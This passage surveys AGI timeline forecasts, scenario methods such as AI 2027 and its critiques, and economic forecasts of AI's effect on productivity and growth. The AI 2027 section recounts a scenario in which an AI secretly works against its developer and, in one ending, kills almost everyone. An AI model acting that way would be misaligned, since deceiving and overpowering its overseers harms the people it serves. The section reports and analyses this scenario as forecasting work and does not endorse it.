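AI that helps build its successors could produce a longer-lasting acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and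 other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A line fitted to past doublings gives dates that are too late if METR is right, but the economists' explanation would mean that progress will slow once spending does.

### The dates laboratory leaders give

The heads of AI laboratories see unreleased models as well as public trends. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'*. He uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. On 25 November another founder, Shane Legg, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg means an AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, a lower standard than matching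 the best human minds.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Davidson's model with 2025 data | AGI | Median 2030 |
| METR's trend from early 2025 | A model completes half of month-long software tasks | September 2027 to mid-2029 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A machine has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
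| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

The forecasts give similar dates for different targets. A model could complete half of all month-long programming tasks and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar office job. The forecasts are also less independent than they look. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had arrived at roughly 2028 more than twenty years earlier, after reading Kurzweil on the growth of computing. Laboratory leaders also gain from optimism, as the engineers of the 1950s did.

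Hassabis has proposed a test harder than any of METR's tasks. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By METR's measure, this task would take one very unusual person at least four years, so forecasters cannot use a trend line based on the working hours of hired programmers to predict when a machine will do it.

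## Visions and scenarios written for the public

Writers who want to describe how the world would change before or after AGI, and not only predict its date, usually produce an undated vision or a scenario. A scenario is a story about how one event might lead to another.

A forecaster writes a scenario by choosing a few drivers, such as the price of computing or the rivalry between two countries, and deciding how each will develop. The forecaster then works through the consequences in order, asking at each step what people would do next, and tells the result as a story. Changing one driver produces a second scenario to compare with the first. Time's *The Futurists* (1966) introduced the public to the method, calling it "scenario writing" and listing it among techniques that seemed "fairly arcane".

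A scenario describes what could follow from its assumptions, but not how likely that is unless the writer adds a probability. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because detail makes it easier to imagine. At a forecasting congress in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the longer story more than three times the probability, although it can't be more likely than the break alone.

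Writers make a different mistake when they pick the most likely event at every step, because the resulting story is too calm. The forecaster Eli Lifland explained why in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Suppose something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but there is a 52 percent chance that it will happen at least once in two years.

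### Licklider's partnership

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent hours converting the results of six experiments to the same units, then needed only seconds to see what they showed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that a computer should do this preparation while a person watched and steered. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, and computers would search, calculate, plot graphs and run simulations. Licklider later controlled funding that could help to realise this vision.

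At the time, a user typically handed a finished program to an operator and waited for a printout. Licklider pointed out that a general who worked this way would lose the battle before the answer came. A computer was too expensive to reserve for one person, so he wanted many people to share it, each with a direct connection. He imagined that in 10 or 15 years, a "thinking center" would combine such a computer with the functions of a library, and a network would connect many such centers.

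Licklider conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, but expected a long period of partnership first. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", a range so wide that no outcome within several centuries could contradict it.

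In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) put Licklider in charge of its computing research. He paid for a large time-sharing project at MIT and supported the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose group demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared screens in 1968. In 1969, under Licklider's successors, ARPA connected the first computers of the ARPANET, from which the internet developed. The ARPANET linked dozens of sites by 1975, within the 10 to 15 years Licklider had imagined it would take to create a thinking centre.

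Licklider's vision was therefore partly self-fulfilling, though engineers were already developing time-sharing when he wrote. He was too cautious about storage, predicting that computers would never hold the full text of the scientific literature, only its figures and references, because the memory would cost billions of dollars. The partnership has also lasted much longer than 15 years. People still direct most computer-aided work in 2026, but language models now propose hypotheses and write programs, tasks he had mostly left to people.

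### *The Year 2000*

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, made forecasting a profession with a public audience. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, and he and Anthony Wiener drew on its work for their 1967 book, *The Year 2000*. They described scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" meant to draw attention to causes and decisions. They first extended long-running trends into a "surprise-free" world, then varied it to produce worlds that were more integrated, more inward-looking or more disorderly.

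The book also lists a hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely by 2000, and these are much easier to check than the scenarios. In 2002 the technology forecaster Richard Albright published ratings from eight experts, who had scored each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45 of the hundred had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The forecasts for computing and communications were much more accurate, at about 80 percent, and Albright attributed this to long, steady trends in the cost and capacity of the underlying hardware.

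Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, checked Albright's method and found it reasonable enough that he did not regrade the items. The best-rated forecasts included "Pervasive business use of computers" and cheap worldwide communication. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Judges disagreed most about vague items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

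Muehlhauser also estimated how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the claims that the innovations were very likely. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 83 percent, so each of the 100 main innovations should have been more likely than that. If they had given every main innovation a 90 percent chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would have been 0.45. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gave every innovation a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25.

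Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read a list headed "very likely" as anything other than predictions. Muehlhauser's more serious reservation is that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same items, so the 45 percent figure could reflect either poor judgement or a difficult list.

### The perceptron in the newspapers

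On 8 July 1958 the *New York Times* printed a wire report on the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Its opening described the machine as the "embryo" of a computer that the US Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

Rosenblatt had shown reporters something much more limited. The perceptron did not exist yet, so he simulated one on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. An operator fed it cards with squares marked on either the left or the right, and after fifty trials the simulation began to distinguish the two kinds. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and gives one answer if the total passes a threshold and another if it does not. When the answer is wrong, the machine adjusts the weights. This was an advance because nobody had to program a rule for left and right,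 but the demonstration gave no evidence about walking or consciousness.

Further down, the report attributed the larger claims to Rosenblatt himself, saying he thought it would be possible "in principle" to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious. The opening sentence presented this possibility as something the Navy expected.

According to the report, the Navy also planned to finish a perceptron that could read and write in about a year, for $100,000. Rosenblatt's team publicly demonstrated its machine, the Mark I, in 1960. It had 400 light sensors and could learn to recognise letters, but it could not read in the ordinary sense. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not learn certain distinctions, such as whether a drawing is all in one piece, and many researchers turned away from neural networks.

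According to the report, later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. Networks with many layers of adjustable weights did these things well by the 2010s. Nobody in 1958 had said when machines would do them, so these were strictly visions and cannot be called late. But readers who took the word "embryo" literally would have expected them within a few years.

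### Japan's Fifth Generation

Publicity had larger consequences in the 1980s, when foreign governments reacted to a Japanese research plan. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers. Engineers had distinguished earlier generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense chips, but the fifth would be defined by its ability to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, using many processors at once. The planners aimed for 100 million to a billion logical steps a second. They also wanted the machines to converse in ordinary language and to translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy, with people correcting the rest.

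Commentators abroad treated this list of research goals as a forecast of Japanese dominance. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck urged Americans to respond before Japan took over the industry. The Pentagon's research agency started its Strategic Computing programme that year and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. The programme's goals included a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. In Britain, the government committed £200 million to the Alvey programme and companies committed another £150 million.

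The Japanese project met some of its technical goals. Its engineers built prototypes with hundreds of processors that performed more than 100 million logical steps a second, but they did not produce computers that conversed or translated at the planned level. Few companies wanted the machines, because ordinary processors had improved so quickly that buyers had little reason to choose specialised hardware with its own programming language. When the project ended in 1992, after spending more than $400 million, the *New York Times* reported that the ministry was offering the software free to anyone. The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that outsiders had exaggerated its aims. That was partly fair, but the Japanese planners themselves had set the translation target.

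The forecast of Japanese dominance was wrong, but not because of the American and British programmes. Policymakers had taken a government's willingness to fund a goal as evidence that its researchers would reach it.

### How *AI 2027* was written

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent scenario, was published on 3 April 2025. It describes, partly month by month, how AI might overtake people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, had left OpenAI the year before. In 2021 he had published a scenario that anticipated $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports.

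The team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on to an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and more than a hundred people commented on drafts. The team made its forecasts of computing power early and used them directly in the story. It made its forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast progress would be afterwards, late in the process. Lifland told AXRP that changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, so these later forecasts served mostly to explain the team's reasoning rather than to determine the plot.

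In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals its leading model. A superhuman coder, an AI better and much faster than the best engineers, arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The company then finds signs that its AI is working against it, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company does not slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down for a few months and people keep control. The team considered the first ending more likely. They tried to write a safer version of the second, with a longer pause, but could not find realistic political events to support it.

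The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the single year the team thought most likely. Their median was later, because AI could arrive decades after that year but only slightly before it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication.

### The timeline model and its critics

The team published a numerical model to support the date. It projected when METR's task horizons, measured at 80 percent success, would reach the length required for a superhuman coder. Lifland put that length at ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks.

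In June 2025 a computational physicist examined the code. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to a curve to which the forecasters gave about a 40 percent probability. It starts with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time. The doublings then add up to a finite total:

*4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months*

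The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. When one reader changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the record about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The model further assumed that AI was already speeding up research. Run backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated a gain of 3 to 30 percent. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model at all, which Lifland confirmed.

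Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that nobody had published a better model. Another reply, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. But titotal did not think being the best available model was enough, because people were basing life decisions on it. They would do better, titotal argued, to make plans that could work in many different futures.

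In December the team replaced the model. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) reported that the new model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old one's, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

### Revisions in both directions

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027 in the story; Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion is 2028 |
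| January 2026 | Median for full automation of coding is late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves to mid-2028, and Lifland's moves earlier by a similar amount |
| November 2026 | Both expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers during 2027 |

The last milestone in the table is harder than automating coding, so the change of view in 2026 was larger than it looks from the dates.

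News coverage of the January dates again showed the effects of publicity. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will not destroy the world soon"), a Romanian report based on a *Guardian* article, compared the new dates with 2027, although Kokotajlo's median had been later than that ever since publication. Later that month, the AI Futures Project published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed.

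The team moved its dates earlier again in April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the new median for coding, and FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists the reasons for the change, including faster growth in METR's task horizons and the performance of coding agents in real work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed its own, later dates to the original project, moved its forecast for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031.

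### Grading the predictions

The story *AI 2027* included numbers, so its writers could check its predictions against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | Story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
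| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how one averages. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally gives 75 percent, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category. METR's task horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that titotal criticised. This is only weak evidence for the model, because curves that agree for a year can still differ enormously by 2030.

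In the story, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the story's pace, the same advance would come 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The new grade leaves out some of the older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so it is not fully comparable with the earlier one. The team judged the early 2026 chapter, on automated coding, very accurate, and the next chapter, in which China merges its AI companies' work into one national effort, mostly wrong. Their largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

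FutureSearch compared the story's text with events and found striking parallels. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview in nearly the same way. Other matches are looser, such as the one between the story's companies sidelining staff who sympathise with AI safety and the Pentagon labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A long story has many passages that could match the news, so parallels chosen afterwards are weaker evidence than the numbers.

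The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, in response to METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put real progress five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of this was below 4 percent. The team had corrected its first model partly by assuming smaller speed-ups from AI, and that assumption now looked too low.

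The update relies heavily on one source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. A figure near the bottom of METR's range would make the five-month lead much shorter.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

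## Forecasting what computers and AI do to productivity and growth

In *AI 2027*, machines gain new abilities and transform the economy within a few years. Ordinary computers took far longer to affect it. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a *New York Times* book review that people could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American businesses had been buying computers for more than thirty years, while the cost of computing, by Nordhaus's measure, fell to less than a thousandth of its earlier level. Yet output per hour had grown only about half as fast since 1973 as it had before.

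Economists call this the productivity paradox. Their explanations differ on how long a new technology takes to raise productivity.

### Why the gains were missing

In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that companies owned too few computers to make much difference. They used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among the things that produce it:

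*contribution to growth = the input's share of income × the input's growth rate*

If companies earn 1 percent of national income from their computers, and the stock of computers grows by 20 percent a year, computers add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Oliner and Sichel estimated that computers added about that much in the 1980s. In 1993 computer hardware made up only about 2 percent of business equipment and buildings. Oliner and Sichel's method assumes that a dollar spent on computers earns the same return as a dollar spent on anything else, so it would miss any unusually large benefits.

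The economic historian Paul David thought that companies had not yet reorganised themselves around computers. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he compared computers with electric motors. Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let owners build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners would abandon a working factory to do this, so manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s, forty years after the power station opened. By then, electricity drove a little over half of factory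 machinery.

David's comparison explains why there was a delay but cannot reliably predict its length. A forty-year delay counted from the first commercial computers in 1951 ends in 1991, shortly before productivity growth picked up, but one counted from the first microprocessor in 1971 ends in 2011, in the middle of another slump.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an accounting explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. The company assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new technology, and output falls to $9 million. Statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity because they do not count the redesign as output. Later, all 100 employees are back in production and make $11 million of goods a year. Statisticians now record a 22 percent rise, although the company is only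 10 percent more productive than when it started. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

The three economists applied this to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. They estimated that the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 would have been about 16 percent higher if official figures had counted the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software.

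### The boom, the slowdown and Gordon's forecast

The gains from computers appeared in the statistics eight years after Solow's remark, then faded.

| Period | Approximate yearly growth of American output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 3.0% |
| 2004–2019 | 1.4% |

In 2000 Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the late-1990s acceleration in labor productivity growth to making and using information technology. By then companies owned many more computers, and computing costs were falling faster than in the 1980s. Solow told the *New York Times* the same year that computers had become visible in the productivity statistics. A forecaster who extended the existing trend in 1995 would have predicted half the productivity growth that followed, and one who did so in 2004 would have predicted twice the actual growth. Smartphones, cloud computing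 and modern machine learning all arrived during the slowdown after 2004.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, had expected the boom to be brief. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that electricity, running water and the car changed almost every part of life, while computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information. Offices could switch from paper to screens only once, and most had done so by 2004. He forecast that output per hour would grow 1.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2040.

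Growth averaged 1.4 percent over the decade before 2025, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, so Gordon's forecast has been only slightly too low. Brynjolfsson has bet him $400 that the average for the 2020s will exceed 1.8 percent.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Many recent forecasts of AI's effect on growth start from tasks instead of past trends. Forecasters estimate how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will cut the cost of each. The best-known pessimistic forecast of this kind is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu.

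Acemoglu relied on a theorem published in 1978 by the economist Charles Hulten. In an efficient economy, a small cost saving in one activity raises TFP by the saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. If a tenth of the economy's output becomes 10 percent cheaper to produce, TFP rises by 1 percent. Acemoglu's main calculation is therefore short:

*19.9% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those profitable to automate within ten years = 4.6% of tasks*

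*27% saving on labour × labour's share of costs, about 55% = about 15% saving on each task*

*4.6% × 15% = about 0.7% higher TFP after ten years*

He took the 19.9 percent from researchers' ratings of which tasks language models could speed up, weighting the tasks by their value. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision that compared the cost of building a system with the wages it would save. The 27 percent was the average result of two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support.

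Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the abstract of Acemoglu's April draft, which forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years. The published version gives 0.66 percent, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. American TFP has recently grown by about 1 percent a year, so on this forecast a decade of AI would add less than one year's usual growth. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have results that are easy to judge.

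The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it covers only some of the ways AI could raise output. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu dismissed AI's effect on research in a single sentence. It argues that using computing-intensive methods in more fields of science could alone double productivity growth.

### Goldman Sachs's larger estimate

A year before Acemoglu's draft, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They used a US government database that divides work into 39 kinds of activity and rates the difficulty of each on a seven-point scale. They judged that generative AI could do 13 of the activities at difficulty four or below, and they excluded jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. They estimated that AI could automate a quarter of American work, or 15 to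 35 percent under other assumptions.

The economists expected AI to replace 7 percent of workers and assist another 63 percent. They forecast that it would raise annual growth in output per hour by just under 1.5 percentage points for ten years, and eventually raise world output by 7 percent.

Goldman Sachs later compared its forecast with Acemoglu's. Its economists expected American output to rise by 15 percent over ten years, while he expected 1.1 percent. *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* reports that two assumptions explained more than 80 percent of the gap. Goldman Sachs assumed that AI would automate 25 percent of tasks, while Acemoglu assumed 4.6 percent. It also expected displaced workers to move to other productive work, including tasks that did not yet exist, a shift that Acemoglu had left out.

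Putting other inputs into Acemoglu's formula shows how much depends on the share of tasks:

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Saving on each | Rise in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Every exposed task is profitable to automate | 19.9% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Goldman Sachs's share of tasks | 25% | 15% | 3.8% |
| The same share, with twice the saving | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |

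The two forecasts also cover different decades. Acemoglu's ten years began in 2024, while Goldman Sachs's begin once companies have widely adopted AI, a date its economists did not try to predict. Their near-term forecast, in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, was much lower, with AI adding 0.4 percentage points to American growth by 2034. They agreed with Acemoglu that many exposed tasks were not yet worth automating.

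As of late 2026, Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks AI will affect looks too low. His exposure ratings date from the GPT-4 era, and models can now complete software tasks that take people many hours. The price of reaching a given test score has also fallen by at least a factor of five each year, so more tasks should be profitable to automate than a study of computer vision suggested. The saving on each task is less certain, because a tool that speeds up simple writing may save little on work that someone has to check line by line.

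Data on adoption give Acemoglu more support. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) of the Federal Reserve found that AI use was growing rapidly, but most companies were using it lightly or not at all. The formula counts only savings that companies actually make, so better models don't change its result until companies use them.

### When machines do the research

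Much larger forecasts come from models in which machines also produce new ideas. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones compared such models in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). A common equation for the growth of ideas is:

*dA/dt = R · A^φ*

Here A is productivity, which rises with the stock of ideas, and R is the amount of research. The exponent φ sets how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is negative if people find the easy ideas first and each new one takes more work.

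If only people can do research, R can grow in the long run only about as fast as the population. If machines can do it, higher productivity pays for more machines, and they do more research. In the simplest case, R rises in proportion to A:

*dA/dt = A^(1+φ)*

If φ is zero, productivity grows at a constant rate. If φ is negative, growth slows down. If φ is positive, growth keeps accelerating, and A becomes infinite at a finite date, like the task horizons in the first *AI 2027* model. No real economy could produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop applying before that date, but growth could become very fast by then. Aghion, Jones and Jones also model people investing the extra output in more machines for production, which can make growth explode even when ideas are getting harder to find.

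Economists usually reserve the term "explosive growth" for rates above 30 percent a year, at which output doubles in less than three years. The world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent a year.

The main counterargument in the same paper is that tasks depend on one another. Faster drug discovery doesn't help patients much if clinical trials take as long as before. As machines make some tasks nearly free, spending moves to the tasks machines cannot do, which then limit growth. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who explained in the 1960s why live music and teaching get more expensive as factories become more productive.

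How tightly the slow tasks limit output depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose machines do a share s of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and everyone they displace moves to the remaining tasks. Leaving aside capital and land, output can rise at most by this factor:

*(1 − s)^(1/ρ − 1)*

The number ρ is negative when tasks depend on one another, and the further it lies below zero, the tighter the limit.

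| Share of tasks automated | Highest output if the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions | Highest output if ρ = −0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 345 times |

Output stays finite as long as people must do any of the tasks, but the limit can be very high. An economy that grew 2.5-fold in five years would be growing by about 20 percent a year. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last tasks, so slow growth after machines have taken over a third of the work would be weak evidence about what happens when they take over the rest.

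### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked in official statistics for early signs of explosive growth. He reasoned that very cheap computing can speed up the whole economy in one of two ways. Consumers could spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these become cheaper, or companies could substitute computing for labour and other inputs so easily that computing comes to dominate production.

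Nordhaus tested for both possibilities. If the first is under way, information goods should take a rising share of spending, even though their prices are falling. If the second is under way, the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, information equipment should make up a rising share of capital, and productivity growth should accelerate. Most of the tests failed, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and information equipment's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that an explosion would still be many decades away.

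Repeating the tests with 2026 data would give a more mixed result. Companies are buying computing equipment at an extraordinary rate, and labour's share of American income has fallen to about 55 percent. But TFP growth has not clearly accelerated, and some computing parts have become more expensive. Carollo and colleagues found that data centre demand had raised memory chip prices.

The tests would also give little warning of a sudden change, because they extend past trends in how far computers can replace people. A machine able to do most jobs could break those trends within a few years.

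### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes a simulation by Epoch AI that combines several of these ideas and that anyone can run online. The first part of the model calculates how much computing power people can buy by investing in chips and research, allowing for better hardware and algorithms. The second converts that computing power into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third calculates output, some of which people invest in more AI, and the cycle repeats.

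In the model, an imaginary planner chooses all investment to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the standard settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent. The standard value of ρ is −0.65, as in the table above, so Baumol effects slow growth less than many economists expect.

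GATE predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It also calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of everything it produced. The model's planner spends this much because AI could eventually do work for which employers now pay about $50 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* attributes such unrealistic results partly to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. The model also leaves out the time companies take to adopt a technology, which David thought was the main reason for the productivity paradox.

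Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that investors were unsure how much AI could automate, that AI companies received only part of the benefit of their research, and that displaced workers never moved to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive at around full automation. They concluded that people should not be confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it is impossible. That conclusion is reasonable, since the model's results depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to test.

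### Data centres and productivity in 2026

AI's clearest effect on the American economy so far has come from building data centres rather than from using AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that companies were spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), on data centres and on computing and communications equipment. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which this spending had stayed on its earlier trend.

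By the third quarter of 2026, spending had risen above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. But about three-quarters of that extra spending went on imports, which count towards other countries' output. Furman found that the construction boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The accompanying rise in share prices made investors richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total effect to 0.6 percent.

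These figures are much smaller than the ones in the headlines a year earlier. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's September 2025 calculation that the American economy would have grown at a yearly rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of that year without data centres and related technology. That calculation removed one kind of spending and left everything else unchanged. The newer one allows for imports and for the Federal Reserve, which would probably have set lower interest rates without the boom and so encouraged other investment.

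Other economists' estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 range from 92 percent to roughly zero, largely because they treated imports differently. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* quotes Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs, who put the contribution of AI investment at "basically zero". This is compatible with the bank's optimistic 2023 forecast, which Briggs co-wrote, because that forecast was about what companies would gain from using AI. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports an estimate by Capital Economics, a research firm, that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and would add about as much in 2026.

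Productivity figures are harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson calculated that American output per hour grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average rate of the previous decade. He believes companies are moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". The Decoder points out that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, and that spending on data centres may itself have raised output.

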